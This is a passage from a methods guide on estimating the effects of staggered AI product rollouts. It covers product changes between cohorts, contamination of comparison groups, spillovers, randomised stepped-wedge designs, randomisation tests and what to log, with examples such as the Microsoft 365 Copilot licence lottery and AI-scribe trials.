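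Their tests don't reject parallel trends, and placebo tests with random dates and places support the results. But they chose comparison areas by matching and excluded observations without comparable trends before treatment, so the flat pre-trends partly result from that selection. The effect on power quality reverses at data centres with their own generators, and this finding doesn't depend on the selection. Such centres can cover spikes in demand without drawing on the grid, so one would expect a reversal if AI demand caused the disturbances.

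Neither the Chicago studies nor this one estimates the effect of launching a language model in one country or region before another. Golden and colleagues come closest, but their treated areas are where the computers are, not where the users live. A launch by region would raise further problems, some of which also affect rollouts across branches.

### The product changes between cohorts

An AI product can change several times during one evaluation, whereas a rebuilt estate stays much the same after it opens. Claude models released during He and colleagues' study include Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A branch that starts in August therefore receives a different treatment from one that starts in March, even though the product has the same name.

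In this invented example, a company launches a sales assistant in the north in the first quarter and in the south in the third. The original version adds 2 sales per employee. In the third quarter, a new version replaces it everywhere and adds 4. The example assumes that employees don't get better with practice.

| True effect | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
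| North | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| South | Not launched | Not launched | 4 | 4 |

The separate effects for each cohort and period show that practice did not cause the growth in the tool's effect. In its first quarter the south gains 4, the same as the north gains in that calendar quarter and twice what the north gained in its own first quarter. If practice had caused the growth, the south would have started at 2. Averaged by event time, the effects are 3, 3, 4 and 4, so a reader of the event-study plot would probably conclude that staff learned to use the tool.

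Effects that line up by calendar date suggest a product change, while effects that line up by event time (time since launch) suggest learning. The pattern is less clear if regions differ in how much they can gain, or if the product improves a little every month. In general, steady learning can't be told apart from steady product improvement, because event time is the calendar date minus the launch date. A sudden jump in every treated cohort in the month of a known release is easier to interpret.

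The older regression would give the wrong estimate in this example, because it also compares the south's gain of 4 at launch with the north's gain of 2 from the new version. That comparison gives an effect of 2, half the true value.

He and colleagues tested whether AI users gained more than non-users after each of those three releases. The additional gains were +0.16 log points after Sonnet 4.5, −0.01 after Opus 4.5 and −0.25 after Opus 4.6, none statistically significant. A placebo test with August 2025 as an invented release date gave +0.09. These numbers are too noisy to show whether better models helped. Every user could switch in the same month, and the logs don't record which model anyone used.

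The Chicago sensors may have changed in a similar way. Delays took several months to appear, and Topper and Ferrazares suggest that the detection software improved as it received more data. Alerts rose over time in every district, but gun violence also rose from 2020.

### Comparison units already use AI

A firm can withhold its official AI tool from a branch, but it usually can't stop staff there from using another one. Suppose that AI adds 10 units of output for each worker who uses it, and that before the launch 30 per cent of staff in every branch use AI through their own accounts. If the official tool raises this to 90 per cent in the treated branches, the estimated effect is 0.6 × 10 = 6 units per worker. This is the right estimate for a firm deciding whether to buy the licences, but it is too low as a measure of the effect of 90 per cent use compared with no AI, which is 0.9 × 10 =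 9.

The estimate can then shrink even though AI is as useful as before. If unofficial use in the comparison branches rises to 60 per cent over the next year, their output rises by 3 and the estimate falls from 6 to 3. On an event-study plot, this looks like an effect that wears off. The raw averages for each group show which has happened, because output falls in the treated branches if the effect wears off and rises in the comparison branches if their staff find their own tools. A survey of AI use in both groups would confirm the cause.

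He and colleagues could measure the problem because their company labels pull requests that it attributes to AI. Of the 113 developers with no recorded use of the official tools, 36 had written at least one labelled pull request. Of the 451 adopters, 87 had written one before their first recorded use. For those 87, the baseline already contained some of the effect, and on a plot their early use appears as an upward slope before the official date. A pre-trend test would then reject the design, even though trends may have been parallel before anyone used AI.

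When He and colleagues also counted labelled pull requests as AI use, their first estimate rose from 0.354 to 0.410. They conclude that the original definition was conservative. Part of the increase may be mechanical, because a developer who writes 40 pull requests in a month is more likely to have a labelled one than a developer who writes four.

### Effects that cross borders

Chicago's dispatchers rarely send officers outside their own district, so sensors in one district were unlikely to delay calls in the next. Topper and Ferrazares added an indicator for districts bordering one with sensors and found no sign of a spillover. Online markets have no similar restriction, so a rollout in one region can more easily affect another.

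Suppose sellers in each of two regions get 100 online orders a week, and the total of 200 is fixed. A company launches an AI tool for sellers in one region, and they win 10 orders from sellers in the other. Orders are now 110 and 90, so the difference-in-differences estimate is 10 − (−10) = 20. The tool raised orders by 10 in the region that has it but left the market total unchanged, so the company would be wrong to read the estimate as a forecast of the gain from a national launch.

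Orders in the comparison region also drop in the raw averages when the other region gets the tool. The rings that evaluators draw around a rebuilt estate don't help, because an online seller 500 miles away may compete as directly as one next door. Sellers' exposure differs in other ways, such as how much of their trade was with customers in the treated region before the launch. Sellers with mostly local customers would be a less exposed comparison group, but they may be on a different trend.

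Golden and colleagues face a similar difficulty with electricity prices. When the lines between two zones have spare capacity, extra demand in one raises prices in both, so the estimated price effect is too small. Developers in the same company can also affect each other. In He and colleagues' study, all developers' work waits in the same queue, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. To limit this problem, He and colleagues count the pull requests that developers write, since the number accepted depends partly on reviewers.

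### When almost everyone has adopted

Comparison units can run out quickly. A study by He and colleagues cites a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, in which over 70 per cent of developers reported using AI daily. At the company they studied, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the AI label by April 2026. After the release of Opus 4.6 in February, only 36 developers had any months without recorded AI use, for a total of 61 developer-months.

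Imputation must estimate what would have happened in early 2026 from this small group. Its estimates stop being statistically significant six months after adoption, although they are no smaller than the estimate for the first month. Wider intervals at later event times usually indicate a shortage of comparison units. The remaining developers are also unusual. Those who still avoid AI in such a company may do a different kind of work, so the group's trend can change as members leave it.

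An evaluator can anticipate the shortage by counting the untreated units in each calendar period, as in the table of branches above. It does not show in plots by event time, because each point averages over several calendar dates. The Chicago rollout shows how much estimates can depend on units that are never treated. The last district to receive sensors got them in May 2018, 16 months after the first, and ten districts never did. Without those ten, no untreated district remains after May 2018, and no method can estimate effects 16 months or more after installation without assumptions about how effects develop. When Topper and Ferrazares dropped the ten districts, the estimates stayed positive but became too imprecise to support a conclusion.

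Once every unit has the technology, an evaluator can still compare units that use it under different rules. All the branches in Gong and colleagues' study had the AI assistant, and the study compared quotas of 100 and 200 queries. That design would work in an industry where every firm uses AI. However, the estimated gain of 7 per cent is the effect of a lower quota, so it doesn't measure what the company would lose by withdrawing the assistant.

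## Planning a rollout whose effects can be estimated

Evaluators usually arrive after someone else has set the start dates, often for reasons nobody recorded. A firm, agency or AI developer that hasn't yet set its dates can avoid most of the resulting problems by randomising the rollout order.

### Drawing the order by lot

In a stepped-wedge trial, the organiser randomly assigns units to waves that start treatment at different times, and by the end every unit has the treatment. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, recommend it when the organiser expects more good than harm, or can't deliver the treatment everywhere at once. Both are usually true of a software rollout. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* adds that delaying some units mainly to measure the effect is ethical only if the organisation has real doubt about the benefit.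 If it has to launch in phases anyway, randomising the order doesn't add to the total waiting time.

Random order gives the comparison a different basis. If $G$ is a unit's wave and $Y_t(\infty)$ its outcome without treatment, then on average over the possible draws

$$E[Y_t(\infty) \mid G = g] = E[Y_t(\infty)] \quad \text{for every wave } g \text{ and period } t$$

If a lottery assigns regions to waves, a region about to win a large contract is as likely to land in the last wave as in the first. Early and late waves therefore have the same expected level of untreated sales, and so the same expected change. Parallel trends follows from the lottery, whether the analyst measures sales in pounds or logarithms. The analyst should still compare different waves in the same period, because a before-and-after comparison within one wave includes the effects of everything else that changed. Random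 order doesn't prevent anticipation or spillovers.

Random assignment also balances the waves only on average. UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin, gave 66 clinicians an AI scribe, which drafts notes from recorded consultations, in three random waves over 24 weeks. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports professional fulfilment before the trial, on a scale from 1 to 5, as 3.66 in the first wave, 3.56 in the second and 3.08 in the third. The first wave started 0.35 points ahead of the other two combined. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* gives the trial's estimate of the scribe's effect on fulfilment as 0.14, less than half of that gap. The trial's statistical model allows each clinician a different starting level, which removes much of the imbalance.

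To reduce this risk in advance, the organiser can group similar units into blocks and randomise the order within each block, so that every wave gets a similar mix. UW Health did this by medical specialty, but the waves still differed in fulfilment. If the main outcome is measured before launch, it is usually the best variable for forming blocks. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial with 238 doctors and no staggering, balanced its groups on earlier burnout, time spent on notes and clinic days per week. *Designing a stepped wedge trial* found that most stepped-wedge trials use simple randomisation, although blocks or other restrictions are often feasible.

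### How much of the earlier gap to subtract

With a random order, the analyst could compare treated and untreated regions after launch and ignore earlier outcomes. Difference-in-differences instead subtracts the whole earlier gap. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, show that, under random timing and no anticipation, subtracting any fixed share $\beta$ of it gives an unbiased estimate:

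$$\hat\theta_\beta = \text{gap after launch} - \beta \times \text{gap before launch}$$

Suppose treated regions sell 5 more than untreated ones after launch and, by chance, sold 2 more before it. The estimate is 5 with $\beta = 0$, 3 with $\beta = 1$ and 4 with $\beta = 0.5$. All three methods are right on average over the possible draws, but they aren't equally precise. If outcomes vary equally in both periods, have a correlation of $\rho$ between them, and the effect is the same everywhere, the variances are proportional to

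$$\beta = 0: \ 1 \qquad \beta = 1: \ 2(1-\rho) \qquad \beta = \rho: \ 1 - \rho^2$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the first two variances are equal and the third is a quarter smaller. With a correlation near 1, difference-in-differences is almost as precise as the best choice of $\beta$. Roth and Sant'Anna estimate the best $\beta$ from the data and extend the method to staggered dates. If the dates aren't random and the analyst relies on parallel trends, only $\beta = 1$ is justified.

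They applied the method to a training programme for which the Chicago police had assigned officers' dates at random. The data cover 5,537 officers over 72 months. Standard errors were 1.4 to 8.4 times smaller than with Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator. For complaints against officers, one version of the new estimate ruled out reductions of more than 13 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the older method.

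The same programme shows how a lottery can break down. Some officers may have volunteered for training before their assigned date, and the data contain only the date they actually trained. Officers in the pilot and in special units hadn't followed the lottery, and when Roth and Sant'Anna included them, earlier use of force differed significantly between officers with different training dates. An organisation should record both the assigned and actual dates, and compare units by the assigned date.

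### Randomisation tests

A random order also gives a way to test for an effect that doesn't depend on a large sample:

1. Compute the estimate with the real dates.
2. Redraw the order under the same rules, including the blocks.
3. Recompute the estimate with the redrawn dates and the outcomes unchanged.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of draws, counting the real one, whose estimate is at least as large as the real estimate.

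If the tool has no effect on any unit, outcomes would have been the same in any rollout order, so the real estimate is one of the draws from random reorderings of the rollout, and the test of that hypothesis is exact. To test whether the average effect is zero, which allows gains in some units and losses in others, Roth and Sant'Anna divide each estimate by its standard error before comparing the draws. That version is valid in large samples.

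The number of possible launch orders limits how small the p-value can be. If units launch one at a time on fixed dates, a test at the 5 per cent level needs at least four units, as Chen (2026) notes in *Randomization inference on cell effects under absorbing treatment onset*. With three units there are only 6 possible orders, so the p-value can't fall below 0.17. With four units there are 24 orders, and the minimum is 0.042. In a review of 160 stepped-wedge trials that Chen cites, the median trial had 11 groups in five waves, which allows several hundred thousand orders if the waves are nearly equal in size.

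A firm with very few branches can instead draw each branch's date separately from a long list of possible dates. In Chen's simulations, the tool raised the outcome by one standard deviation of its normal variation. A rank-based test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting this with 200 possible dates for a single branch, or with 50 per branch for two branches, 30 for three and 20 for four. When neighbouring periods had a correlation of 0.5, the list had to be about three times as long. A longer record helps only if it allows more possible dates.

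Rejecting the hypothesis of no effect shows only that the tool affected at least one branch in at least one period. Chen also tests whether at least one branch gained more than a stated amount in some period, but that test assumes no carry-over, which was doubtful in the GitHub Copilot study.

*Randomization Tests in Observational Studies with Staggered Adoption of Treatment* (2019) extends randomisation tests to adoption dates that nobody randomised. It replaces the known probabilities of a lottery with probabilities of adopting first, estimated from units' characteristics. The p-value is only as reliable as the model of adoption, and it would be misleading if a firm adopted because of a contract missing from the data.

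### Microsoft 365 Copilot: a lottery for scarce licences

Microsoft 365 Copilot adds generative AI to Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. In its first year firms could buy only 300 licences each, and Microsoft used the shortage to run an experiment. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Each firm agreed to give out at least 50 licences by lottery and to recruit at least two workers for each of those licences. Three of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft.

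The lottery decided who got a licence but not when, so the experiment isn't a stepped wedge. Firms started on different dates, between September 2023 and April 2024, but every firm had its own control group. The regression compares workers with and without a licence in the same firm, so it makes no forbidden comparisons. The data begin at least four months before each firm's start and run for up to 24 weeks after it. Dillon and colleagues compared the groups on 25 measures before the start and found no significant differences. They used difference-in-differences for precision, since the lottery already made a simple comparison unbiased.

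More than 90 per cent of workers with a licence used it at least once, but the average worker used it in only 41 per cent of weeks. Weekly use peaked at 55 per cent of licence holders and settled at around 37 per cent. Average use ranged from 6.3 per cent of weeks at one firm to 75 per cent at another. The table gives the main estimates, with standard errors in brackets:

| Outcome | Average before | Effect of getting a licence | Effect of regular use |
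| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours a week on email | 11.65 | −1.29 (0.19) | −3.56 (0.44) |
| Hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.18 | +1.44 (0.21) | +3.96 (0.52) |
| Hours a week in Teams meetings | 5.22 | +0.08 (0.05) | +0.19 (0.11) |
| Hours from start to completion of a shared document | 288 | −42 (16) | −73 (28) |
| Documents completed a week | 0.76 | +0.03 (0.02) | +0.07 (0.05) |

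The last column uses the lottery as an instrument for using Copilot in at least half of the weeks. It attributes the whole effect to these regular users, which overstates their savings if occasional users also saved time. The two email estimates imply that the lottery turned about 36 in every 100 workers into regular users. If another 50 were occasional users who each saved half an hour, regular users would have saved about 2.9 hours, not 3.6. The estimated effect of getting a licence doesn't depend on the assumption that only regular users saved time.

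The lottery makes these estimates credible for the workers who took part, but not necessarily for others. Most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the lottery, as Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) noted in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, an earlier report on the experiment. The outcomes measure time and activity in Microsoft's software, so fewer hours on email don't show that workers produced more.

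For the median worker, only 11.9 per cent of close colleagues had a licence. The experiment therefore estimates the effect of giving the tool to one person in a team, but meetings may change only when the whole team has it. Dillon and colleagues found no significant difference between workers with more and fewer licensed colleagues, but even in the half with more, an average of only 37 per cent of colleagues had one. A firm that wants to know the effect of a full launch should randomise whole teams, branches or regions, although it will then have fewer units to compare.

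### Twenty-four regions in four waves

Suppose a company plans to launch an AI sales assistant in 24 regions, six per quarter. It ranks the regions by last year's sales, divides the list into six blocks of four, and randomly assigns one region from each block to each wave. There are $(4!)^6$, or about 191 million, possible orders. In a variant, the company randomly picks four of the six regions in the last wave to wait another four quarters.

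| Quarter | Effects that the plain plan can estimate | Untreated regions, plain plan | Untreated regions, four held back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Wave 1 at launch | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | Wave 1 after one quarter, wave 2 at launch | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | Wave 1 after two quarters, wave 2 after one, wave 3 at launch | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | None | 0 | 4 |
| 5 to 7 | None | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | None | 0 | 0 |

Under the plain plan, the company can never estimate effects beyond two quarters after launch, however long it collects data, nor can it estimate the effect on wave 4. The two-quarter estimate comes from six regions. The estimates from the first three quarters remain valid after the last wave launches.

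From quarter 4, the company can estimate only how the tool's effects differ between waves, as in the earlier example with two treated areas. It could add the launch effect from earlier waves to that difference, but only if the product hasn't improved since.

Alibaba gave up its comparison group even sooner. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports an experiment in which the company gave an AI assistant to a random share of 5,940 new customer-service agents for four weeks, then launched it to all agents the next day. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a second experiment, which randomised 647 workers for 17 days and also ended with a launch to everyone. After the launches, neither experiment had an untreated group for measuring whether the effects lasted.

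Holding back four regions extends the estimates to six quarters after launch. If a new version arrives in quarter 5, the company can also see whether the gap between treated and untreated regions widens, whereas under the plain plan every region changes at once.

Four regions are a small comparison group, so the company should check what it could detect. Suppose each region's quarterly sales vary by 3 per cent around its usual level, independently from quarter to quarter. With $n_1$ treated and $n_0$ untreated regions, $m$ quarters of earlier data and $k$ quarters of later data, the standard error in per cent is

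$$3\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{k}\right)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)}$$

An effect of 2.8 standard errors has an 80 per cent chance of being significant at the 5 per cent level. The table gives that effect as a percentage of sales:

| Comparison | 1 earlier quarter | 4 earlier quarters | 8 earlier quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wave 1 and 18 untreated regions, quarter 1 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
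| Wave 1 and 6 untreated regions, quarter 3 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Waves 1 to 3 and 4 held-back regions, average of quarters 4 to 7 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 2.8 |

The third comparison, which is possible only with the hold-back, is the most sensitive with any of these amounts of earlier data because it averages over four quarters. Going from one earlier quarter to four helps much more than going from four to eight. The real figures would be somewhat higher because the formula ignores the extra uncertainty from estimating the noise with so few regions, and because bad quarters often follow bad quarters.

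If the tool raises sales by 3 per cent, holding back four regions for four quarters loses the company 4 × 4 × 0.03 = 0.48, or about half of one region's quarterly sales. The company can compare that with what it would pay in licence fees for a tool that doesn't work. If it already has good evidence that the tool helps, the hold-back is harder to justify, especially where the tool affects patients' or residents' safety.

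### When managers refuse a lottery

A refusal often concerns only a few units. If managers insist that three regions go first, the company can let them, leave those regions out of the main analysis and draw the order of the other 21. The estimates then describe the 21. Failing that, some ways of setting dates are easier to defend than others:

| Rank | Basis for the dates | Main weakness | What to keep |
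| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A calendar that predates the product | Something else may happen on the same dates | A dated copy of the calendar, the reasons for its order, scheduled and actual dates |
| 2 | A published scoring rule | Few units score close to a cut-off | The rule, its inputs, every unit's score, any exceptions |
| 3 | Capacity limits | A limit doesn't determine who goes first | The queue at each date, requests to move up, who approved them |

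A schedule set long before the rollout ranks first because the people who set it couldn't have been reacting to news about the tool or a unit's current prospects. The contract-review dates in the GitHub Copilot study are an example. A company could also use the dates on which its regional offices were already due for new computers. But new computers may raise sales on their own, so the evaluator should list everything else that happens on those dates and check whether those events had a similar effect in earlier years.

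With a scoring rule, the company ranks regions on stated criteria and launches in that order. Regions on either side of a cut-off, such as those ranked 6th and 7th, may be nearly identical but start a quarter apart. The comparison is credible only near the cut-offs. Four waves have three cut-offs, so taking two regions on each side gives 12 usable regions. Each region that just misses a cut-off can serve as a comparison for only one quarter before its own launch, whereas failed applicants to a grant programme can stay untreated for much longer. The company should publish the criteria and weights before anyone calculates a score, because managers who know the cut-off can adjust their figures to reach it. It should also leave recent sales out of the score, or the first wave will contain regions that have just had an unusually good or bad quarter.

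Capacity limits come last because having trainers for only six regions a quarter explains why the launch takes a year, but not which regions go first. If the trainers follow a travel route, the order may have little to do with sales. If regions can ask to move up, the ones expecting growth will probably ask. A limit is most useful as a reason to hold a lottery, as with the 300 Copilot licences.

Launch dates are sometimes close to random among units that all eventually start. Roth and Sant'Anna cite a study of US social security office closures, where an area's characteristics predicted whether its office would close but not when. To check whether dates are close to random, they suggest testing whether waves differed in past outcomes or fixed characteristics, and whether the analysis finds a false effect when the launch date is set a few periods too early. Like pre-trend tests, these checks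 can easily miss a real difference, so the written reasons for the dates matter as much as the p-values.

### What to log from the start

Some of this information is impossible to reconstruct later. Hemming, Taljaard and Grimshaw (2019), in *Introducing the new CONSORT extension for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials*, describe a standard for reporting a randomised rollout, but an organisation can report only what it has recorded. The minimum is:

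- **Product version, by unit and date.** Afshar and Baumann warn that the scribe's vendor could change it without notice. At Mass General Brigham, another US health system, a rollout replaced an older AI documentation tool with its next version one practice at a time, according to *Comparative effectiveness of ambient documentation tools in primary care*. Changes to the surrounding software count too. Before the UW Health trial began, a new note template cut the accuracy of diagnostic coding from 79 to 35 per cent, as Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2025) report in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*. A manual review of 797 visits found the problem. The team's statistical monitoring showed use of the scribe falling by 6.8 percentage points in that period, but with only 20 clinicians the interval ran from a fall of 18.5 to a rise of 4.8.
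- **Actual use, in treated and untreated units.** Licence counts are not enough, as the Copilot figures show. The log should cover other AI tools that staff use, through a short survey if necessary, because unofficial use in untreated regions shrinks the estimate.
- **The reason for each date.** Record who set it, when, and what they knew, along with the assigned date, the date on which the unit heard about it, in case it reacted early, and the date of first use.
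- **Outcomes before launch.** Collect at least as many periods as the power calculation requires, which is about four quarters in the example if the company wants to detect an average gain of 3.3 per cent. If the order isn't random, the company needs enough periods to detect a drift that would change its conclusion, which is usually more.
- **Outcomes in bordering regions, including any outside the rollout.** Under a random order, the number of treated neighbours also varies partly by chance. The evaluator can compare untreated regions that have the same number of neighbours but different numbers of treated ones. If their sales differ, the tool is probably affecting regions that don't have it. For online sales, the log should cover competing regions instead of bordering ones.
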